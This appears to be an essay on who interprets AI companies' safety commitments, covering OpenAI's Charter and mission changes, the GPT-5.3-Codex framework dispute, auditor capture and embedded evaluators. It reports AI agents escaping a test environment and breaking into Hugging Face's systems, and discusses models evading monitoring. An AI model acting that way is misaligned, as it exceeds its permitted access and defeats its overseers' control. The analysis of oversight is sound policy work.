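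Clarifying one term can also shift the dispute to another term. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google shipped an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, a material increase on any ordinary reading. But when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations.

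Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic, doubted that a rule's meaning is settled even in its core cases. He asked what the park rule would mean for local patriots who wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was meant to exclude this one. Fuller concluded that readers need to know a rule's purpose to apply it, even in easy cases.

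Lon Fuller argued that a rule banning vehicles from a park might not apply to a truck mounted as a war memorial, because even a seemingly clear rule must be read in light of its purpose. He was right about the truck, but his point is risky when a company interprets its own rules. A park-keeper gains nothing by admitting the memorial, whereas a company about to launch a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the rule was not meant to cover it. If the company can appeal to purpose in every clear case, the threshold does not restrain it.

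### What precision costs

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, treats precision as a question of when to work out what a principle requires. Whoever writes a specific threshold does this in advance, while a broad aim leaves it to everyone who later applies it. A threshold therefore takes more effort to write but less to apply.

Suppose a specific threshold takes 100 units of effort to draft and 1 per use, while a broad aim takes 10 to draft and 4 per use. After 30 uses, each has taken 130 units in total. The aim takes less effort before that point (50 units against 110 after 10 uses), and the threshold takes less after it (200 against 410 after 100 uses).

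The choice depends partly on what counts as a use. Kaplow included people who consult a rule before acting as well as officials who enforce it. A company that launches ten models a year needs three years to reach 30 launches, but its engineers might ask 30 times in a week whether their projects need a safety review. Counting those questions strengthens the case for a specific threshold, but obsolescence weakens it. If technology forces the company to redraft the threshold every year, each redraft costs another 100 and saves 3 per use, so it takes about 33 uses to pay for itself.

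Using an AI model to apply a written aim may also change the calculation, because the model can exercise some judgement in every conversation with little effort. If the effort of applying the aim fell from 4 to 1.5 per use, the break-even point would rise from 30 uses to 180.

The model leaves out who bears the costs and who benefits. A company that publishes an aim saves 90 on drafting, while much of the later cost falls on the journalists, customers and regulators who try to work out whether it complied. Vagueness can also be worth far more to the company than the saving on drafting. If a threshold would block a launch worth 500 to the company, the company gains by choosing the aim, even though at 100 uses the aim costs everyone together 210 more than the threshold. Vagueness favours whoever has the final say on what the text means. It doesn't always favour management, since a safety team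 can invoke a broad aim against a danger that no threshold covers.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI's mission is a broad aim with an unusually long written record. Gioino collected six versions of it from OpenAI's tax filings, and the wording changed as follows.

| Filings for | What the mission contained or how it changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely; share plans openly |
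| 2018 and 2019 | The promise to share plans openly goes |
| 2020 | Small changes of phrasing |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI must now "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Gioino writes that "safely" appeared in every filing before the last. In the wordings she reproduces, the word first appears in the filing for 2022, although all the earlier ones mention "safe" AI technology. The final edit therefore removed the idea of safety, which had been in the filings longer than the word "safely". It also removed the clause about financial return, which outsiders could have checked against the company's conduct more easily than "safely".

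OpenAI says that its wording changed but its goal of benefiting humanity did not, and there is some evidence for this. The company had used the one-sentence mission in public since 2018, so the 2024 filing made the tax form match. It also still says elsewhere that the mission requires progress on safety. But in 2018 OpenAI published the sentence with several commitments, including one on long-term safety, and the tax form omits them. Whether the goal has stayed the same depends on what became of those commitments.

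### The Charter and the principles of 2026

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

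The promise in OpenAI's Charter is worded like a threshold and includes a number, but the Charter names nobody to decide when it has been met. The promise therefore clearly applies in only a few cases and is open to dispute in many more. If independent forecasters gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI's leaders could reply that the forecasters were wrong, or that OpenAI would get there sooner. They could also deny that the rival was "value-aligned", a term at least as unsettled as "alignment", or point out that the Charter describes the trigger only as "typical".

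On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles under its chief executive's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission sentence but does not mention the Charter.

| Subject | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Altman's principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity; AGI defined | Same sentence, no definition |
| Power | Avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Resist consolidation of power "in the hands of the few"; key decisions not left to AI labs alone |
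| Whom OpenAI serves | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimize conflicts of interest | No matching clause |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist, on a stated trigger | Expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts before going further |
| Safety research | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and promote its adoption | Make safe systems, continue work on alignment and help society build defences |
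| Leadership | Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Build large amounts of infrastructure and lower its cost |
| Publishing | Publish most research for now, less in future | No promise about research; openness about changes to the principles |
| Users | No matching clause | Broad freedom, with caution under uncertainty and looser limits as evidence grows |
| Trade-offs | No matching clause | May give up some user empowerment for resilience |

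The largest difference is in the row on rivals. The 2018 clause loosely ties an action to a condition. The 2026 clause is a forecast that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with others, which would be very hard to break. The new clause on power is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because both OpenAI and its critics can cite it. Altman presents the company's huge purchases of computing power as a way to bring prosperity to everyone, whereas heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI has itself become one of the industry's most powerful companies. In other respects the newer text is better. In it, OpenAI admits that its aims can conflict and gives users some idea of how it will treat them.

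Euronews (2026) wrote that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safer competitor, which went further than what OpenAI said on its own website. The Charter was still there on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, and its promise to assist a rival was unchanged. But in a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

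OpenAI had thus neither withdrawn the promise nor reaffirmed it, which is a case of layering. Altman had committed to being open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and a sentence on the Charter's status would have been a first step toward that.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over the Preparedness Framework shows how a threshold can fail in borderline cases. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The safety report published with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

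Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the safeguards that a High rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The charge was serious because, since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

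The argument concerns one row of a table. For a High cybersecurity model, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (a model acting contrary to its developers' wishes) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, contains the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The risk described there is that a skilled hacking model that can also work alone for long periods might escape OpenAI's monitoring.

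OpenAI reads the phrase about autonomy as a condition on the duty. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models with both capabilities. The framework gives this reading some support, because its safeguards exist to reduce "the associated risk", which in this row depends partly on autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also suggests a misalignment report for any model rated High. In cybersecurity, that report would add little if every model rated High already needed misalignment safeguards.

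Critics answer that the condition doesn't appear in the column of duties, where a reader would look to find out what OpenAI must do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The critics have the more natural reading of the table, but the ambiguity was noticed well before the launch. Stein-Perlman (2025) raised it in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published the day the framework came out. He thought the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, but added that "it's not clear". He was a severe critic of OpenAI, so his doubt counts in favour of the company's good faith. It also shows that a careful reader could find the problem ten months before it mattered.

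Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this, and it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, which the company took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside laboratory's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

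The burden of proof therefore mattered more than the grammar. Under the framework, one way OpenAI can show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the duty applied, OpenAI had to make that case and document it. On its own reading, it had no such duty until someone found autonomous capability, which nobody could reliably measure. OpenAI couldn't rule out hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It couldn't properly test autonomy either, but it didn't make the same assumption there. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

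Neither account of the dispute mentions a public ruling. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, and Gallagher later noted that no independent body exists to resolve such disagreements before a launch. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment. These measures may reduce the practical danger, but they don't settle what the 2025 table required.

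### Giving reasons and leaving room for judgement

A drafter can also write down the reasons for a principle and ask whoever applies it to use judgement. Anthropic took this approach in Claude's constitution. Carlsmith (2026) explained the method in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, speaking for himself rather than for the company.

Carlsmith thinks a model's constitution is closer to a guide for raising the model than to a law that the model looks up and obeys, despite the name. Developers can give it to a model as instructions, but he considers it more important for creating and grading the examples the model learns from. Publishing the constitution also lets outsiders tell intended behaviour from faults. Different teams in a large company shape different parts of a model's behaviour, so writing everything in one place forces the company to notice where its commitments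 conflict.

In an example from Claude's constitution, a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject, even when this plainly won't help the user. The model may then learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. A model that has learned the reason for the rule is more likely to recognize exceptions. The constitution still keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, where Anthropic judged that predictable refusal mattered more than flexibility.

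The method makes a model's behavior harder to predict. Carlsmith wants readers to be able to predict a good deal of what a model will do, but accepts that there may be limits and tensions. He also thinks a constitution should ideally cover every model a company uses, including internal ones, whereas Claude's covers only the main production models. This gap matters because the Codex dispute was about internal use.

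The method is less clearly suited to a committee of people. Training can shape how a model understands a text, but it won't remove a sales director's interest in a launch. Stating a reason can also weaken a duty. OpenAI's table gave a reason beside a safeguard, and the company later used that reason to narrow the safeguard. Written reasons are most useful when the people applying them have little to gain from the answer, or when somebody else can check their work.

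### What to write beside the text

A drafter can get much of the benefit of both a broad aim and a specific threshold by publishing three short additions with the principle. The first states the harm the principle should prevent, and whether readers may use that purpose only to settle doubtful cases or also to make exceptions in clear ones. A company that judges itself should probably let readers use the purpose to extend a duty at any time, but to narrow one only through an amendment published before the launch in question.

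The next step is to define the few words on which cases will depend. For the nerve-agent standard, "release" could mean any use by people outside the company, and "recipe" could mean instructions whose gaps a chemistry graduate could fill from a textbook. A definition also needs a rule for missing evidence. A rule such as "If we have no reliable test for long-range autonomy, we will assume that the model has it" would have settled most of the Codex dispute in advance.

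The third addition is a set of decided examples, mostly borderline cases, that fall on both sides of the line and each come with a reason. For example, the trial at fifty universities counts as a release, because the company cannot control what the users copy. An explanation of how nerve agents affect the body is not a recipe, because doctors need it and it doesn't help anyone make the poison. These examples can later serve as fixed test cases.

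Suppose these additions raise the cost of drafting the aim in Kaplow's model from 10 to 40, but halve the cost of each use from 4 to 2. Between 15 and 60 uses, the annotated aim then costs less in total than either the bare aim or the threshold. At 30 uses, it costs 100 and the others cost 130 each. These figures are invented, but a company can estimate its own by counting how often its staff ask what a principle means.

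In April 2025, OpenAI could have added one such example to its table. The example would describe a model that is rated High in cybersecurity, has no reliable measurement of its autonomy, and is about to be used by thousands of employees. OpenAI could have marked it "safeguards required" or "safeguards not required" in one line, and the argument over which was right could have happened ten months before a launch depended on it.

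## Deciding who interprets the principle

Who decides the cases that a principle leaves open can matter more than how the principle is worded. OpenAI's reading of its own table governed the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody else had the authority to decide. Benjamin Hoadly, an English bishop, argued in a 1717 sermon to George I that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver, no matter who wrote it.

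If a company promises "we will not deploy unsafe models" but its sales department decides what "unsafe" means, adding "under any circumstances" would change nothing. The same wording could have a very different effect if the decision belonged to someone who loses nothing when a launch is delayed.

### How interpreters lose their independence

Money and careers are the most familiar route to capture. Suppose an outside auditor earns $200,000 a year from an AI company and expects four more years of work. If an unfavourable report carries a 30% risk of losing the client, it costs the auditor $240,000 on average (0.3 × 4 × $200,000). If the auditor approves a dangerous model instead, there may be only a 5% chance that anyone finds out. The auditor is then financially better off being honest only if exposure would cost more than $4.8 million ($240,000 ÷ 0.05). An evaluator who hopes the company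 will hire her next year faces a similar calculation.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent checks found that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

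An auditor with no financial stake in a company may still depend on that company for every fact. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the agency's engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

The legal scholar James Kwak described a less visible route to capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He suggested that financial regulators were more likely to adopt a position if it came from people they saw as similar to themselves, people of higher status, or people they knew socially. This influence requires no bribe or job offer, and it is very hard to prove because a regulator who has come to agree with a bank may just have heard a good argument. AI evaluation looks vulnerable to the same influence, since many evaluators and company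 safety researchers belong to the same small field and have worked together.

### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

Sometimes the organization that holds the principle invites the other interests in. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Its leaders expected local opposition, so they promised to work through existing local institutions. In farming, these were the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

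The bargain won the agency supporters who helped protect its electricity programme. In exchange, the colleges' allies came to control its agricultural work, though the agency still described the arrangement as grass-roots democracy. These allies opposed other federal programmes that helped tenants and poorer farmers, and they persuaded the agency to buy much less of the land around its reservoirs for public use.

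Selznick also noticed that an organization can share responsibility without sharing power. The agency did this with local farmers' associations, which carried out its programmes but had little say in them. Similarly, a company that puts its fiercest critic on an advisory panel may give him influence over releases, or only a share of the blame for them. He can find out which by asking whether the company has ever changed a release because the panel objected.

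### How employers taught the courts what compliance meant

US employment law is the best-documented case of independent interpreters adopting the regulated party's reading of a rule. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not define discrimination. The courts' broad readings strengthened the law in some respects, as Mahoney and Thelen describe, but in another respect the courts adopted the employers' own reading.

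An employer who wanted to comply, or to look compliant, had to guess what a court would accept. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended an equal-opportunity office, a written policy, formal evaluations and a grievance procedure. They promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given that idea much support, and employers copied one another.

The people who ran the procedures then reinterpreted the complaints they received. In the early 1990s the sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues interviewed complaint handlers, who often treated a report of discrimination as a personality clash or bad management. A worker might get a transfer without anyone deciding whether the company had broken the law.

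Meanwhile, employers' lawyers were citing the procedures in court as evidence of fair treatment. In 1986 the Supreme Court declined to shield a bank from liability merely because it had a grievance procedure, which apparently required Mechelle Vinson to complain first to the supervisor she accused of harassing her. In 1998, however, the Court gave employers a defence for harassment by supervisors that had not led to a dismissal or similar penalty. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A complaints procedure had become part of the usual way to meet the legal test.

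In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied how judges' treatment of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies had changed, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether each judge merely mentioned a structure, treated it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or deferred to it, inferring fair treatment from its presence without examining whether it worked. Deference grew more common over the period. It was most likely when the workers who sued had little power, and when the legal theory depended on features of the organization that a judge could not observe directly.

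Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data for *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, so hostility to civil rights is a poor explanation for it. Edelman called the whole process legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes from the organizations it is supposed to govern. According to the summary of her later book in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), the structures "appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change discrimination on the ground".

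The court data can't prove that last claim. Most disputes settle or end without a written opinion, and the reasons judges give in their opinions may not be their actual reasons. An employer with a good complaints office may also treat people better and deserve to win more often. But the coders counted deference only where the judge had not seriously examined the structure, so any correct rulings in those cases were correct by luck.

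Some structures did work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private workplaces over about three decades for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to bring women and Black people into management, whereas making a particular person or committee responsible had much broader effects. A judge who only checked that an employer had the usual structures could not have told which ones worked.

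### Five kinds of interpreter in AI

AI companies have tried several arrangements with very different powers since 2023. The table lists METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separately from the assessors at OpenAI because the two companies set different terms.

| Interpreter | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Existing directors | Mostly what management reports | Almost anything, including by dismissing the chief executive |
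| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, from October 2025 | The Foundation's board | The company's safety work; its chair can observe meetings of the business's board | Releases |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees choose their successors; Anthropic chose the first ones | Advance notice of some major decisions | No release directly, but it elects and can remove directors |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, with exceptions | Nothing |
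| Four outside assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House accord, from September 2026 | Each company | Whatever the company grants | Nothing |

**OpenAI's board in 2023** was, on paper, the strongest of them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

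A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal later attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The crisis therefore didn't test how the board interpreted OpenAI's mission, but it showed that the board couldn't enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed. The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that it learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

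OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reported in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares in the business but appoints its whole board. Under the agreement, that board must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

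The weakness in OpenAI's oversight, as Ebrahim points out, is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards and so have to oversee themselves. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026, but this doesn't show that the committee used its power, because management can also pause a run.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from practices he calls risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him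 blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

These are allegations, and Bonta, an elected politician, has his own reasons to be seen taking action. Still, a year after negotiating safeguards within the company, he asked a court to impose more.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is meant to keep financial interests from influencing the choice of directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their special class of shares was designed to let them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

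Choosing directors gives trustees only slow control, since a trustee who objects to one release can at best help choose a board that will think differently about a later one. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. That supermajority may therefore come to include many people who bought shares only for the return.

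In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, in October and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

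Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are better than evaluators might have expected, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

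Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The scheme is weaker than this suggests, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and their agency can order it to change. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team is also kept separate from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with fewer people to consult.

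The access has already revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

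METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half people, with about fifteen staff interviews and no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

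Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the day Amodei made it. On 16 November, the day of Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR is examining one very large training run and the monitoring of models. Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings. Its work looks more like consultancy than oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

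Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these terms, an employee who wants to report that her manager is misreading a safety rule would probably stay silent.

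NPR also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers can then discount findings where access was poor.

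On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

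The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as having the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to catch one dangerous action in ten, and the monitor does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. A judge or journalist who then infers that the company is safe because it has an auditor would repeat the mistake that Edelman and colleagues found in the courts.

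Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited the accord when announcing their evaluators, so it may have encouraged them. But Amodei's pledge came first and was more demanding.

### Insiders, outsiders and a division of labour

Insiders know where the evidence is and can act quickly. An engineer who sees an agent looking for a way out of its test environment can shut it down before an outside panel hears about it. She also knows which test results her colleagues distrust. But her salary, shares and friendships all depend on the company, and the people she would overrule may decide her promotion.

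An outsider can risk being unpopular, but has to learn what happened from people with an interest in the answer, and often arrives after the launch. The employment cases show that formal independence is not enough. Federal judges have life tenure, can order companies to produce documents, and did not depend on the employers in these cases. Many still accepted the employers' own evidence of good conduct, partly because it is much easier to check that an office exists than to check whether it works.

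A company can combine inside and outside interpreters by giving them different powers. Insiders could have the right to stop a test or launch immediately, while only an outside body could let it resume. Insiders could then act quickly in an emergency, and a manager could not restart the work by talking an engineer out of her decision. Mistaken stops would cost money, so the outside body would need a deadline, perhaps ten days, to limit the losses. It would also need all of the insiders' evidence.

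Preferably, someone other than the company should choose that body. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law could let a public agency assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. That would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, but the agency could be captured, or a government could use appointments to punish a company it disliked.

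### Questions for a proposed interpreter

Anyone choosing an interpreter, or judging one that a company has chosen, can ask:

- Who can remove her, and who can make her decision unworkable? OpenAI's directors had a good answer to the first part in 2023 and a bad one to the second.
- What would she lose by giving the unwelcome answer? The list should include future contracts, shares, her next job and the good opinion of her friends.
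- Which facts can she get without the company's permission, and can an employee speak to her privately?
- Does the launch wait while she decides? If it goes ahead anyway, her power is to criticize it.
- May she judge whether a safeguard is good enough, or only whether it exists and runs as designed?
- Must she publish her reasons when she decides in the company's favour, as well as when she decides against it? Who can delete parts of them, and can she say what kind of thing is missing?
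- When has she ruled against the company, and what did it do next? A new interpreter has no record, but she can decide a set of fixed test cases in writing before any launch depends on them.

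## Keeping a principle from becoming a group identity

A reviewer can lose her independence under pressure from people who share her goals. Suppose she works for the company that promised "we will not deploy unsafe models", and her evidence suggests that one of its safety tests catches nothing. Reporting this should be routine. But if her colleagues see the test as proof that their company is the careful one, they may conclude that she has stopped caring about safety.

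A principle can become a group identity in four steps: people moralize it, see holding it as a sign of membership, rank one another by their commitment to it, and then treat doubt as disloyalty. Psychologists have tested these steps only separately, and mostly on topics far from AI, so the full sequence is plausible but not established.

### From moral conviction to a test of loyalty

In 2005 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis published four studies of what moral conviction adds to a strong opinion. In one, students reported their views on abortion in class at the start of a semester. Each later came to a laboratory expecting to meet another student, who was not there. The experimenter asked the participant to take a chair from a stack and sit down, then measured how far it was from the chair meant for the other student. The more closely participants connected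 abortion with their basic sense of right and wrong, the further they sat from the chair of someone they expected to disagree with.

In another of the studies, small groups had to agree on a procedure for settling a disputed issue. Agreeing on procedures is also much of a release committee's work. When group members disagreed about something they saw as moral, they showed less goodwill and had more trouble producing a procedure.

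Moral conviction appears to be distinct from simply having a strong opinion. Its link with social distance remained after researchers controlled for how extreme, important and central the opinion was, according to a passage quoted in *Do Ethical Attitudes Shape Political Behaviours?*, a set of lecture notes. Luttrell and Togans (2021) list later studies by other teams that connect moralized attitudes with distance, animosity and less willingness to compromise.

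Most of this research measures moral conviction without creating it, so people who moralize an issue may also differ from others in other ways. Luttrell and three colleagues addressed this in 2016 by leading half of their participants to see one of their existing opinions as moral, a procedure Luttrell describes in The Jury Expert. Those opinions became harder to change and better predicted what people intended to do. A company might therefore moralize a testing rule just by telling staff that it is a matter of conscience.

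In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) studied how a view becomes a sign of group membership, using a risk on which Americans had not yet taken sides. Each participant read one of three news stories about Zika: an ordinary public-health report, one that linked the virus to global warming, or one that linked it to illegal immigration. The researchers then compared participants who held egalitarian, communal values with those who preferred hierarchy and individual responsibility.

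After the public-health story about Zika, the two groups reacted in much the same way. The global-warming story alarmed the egalitarians more than the other group, and the immigration story alarmed them less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika* adds that one group worried less after the immigration story than after the public-health story. The added link therefore raised concern on one side and also made some readers care less about a virus that could infect them too.

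The experiment recorded feelings immediately after a single story, so it did not show that a lasting identity had formed. Kahan and colleagues note in their abstract that such controversies are rarer than existing theories of risk perception would predict. Most risks never become politically divisive. In related work, Kahan reported that people who are good with numbers are the most partisan when they interpret data, but a preregistered replication in 2021 did not confirm this.

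The best evidence on ranking comes from Dominic Abrams, José Marques and colleagues, who in 2000 asked people to judge members of their own group who departed from its norm. Participants were harder on members who fell short of the norm than on those who overshot it. In a company that prides itself on caution and normally tests for thirty days, a reviewer who asks for sixty therefore risks less disapproval than one who asks for ten.

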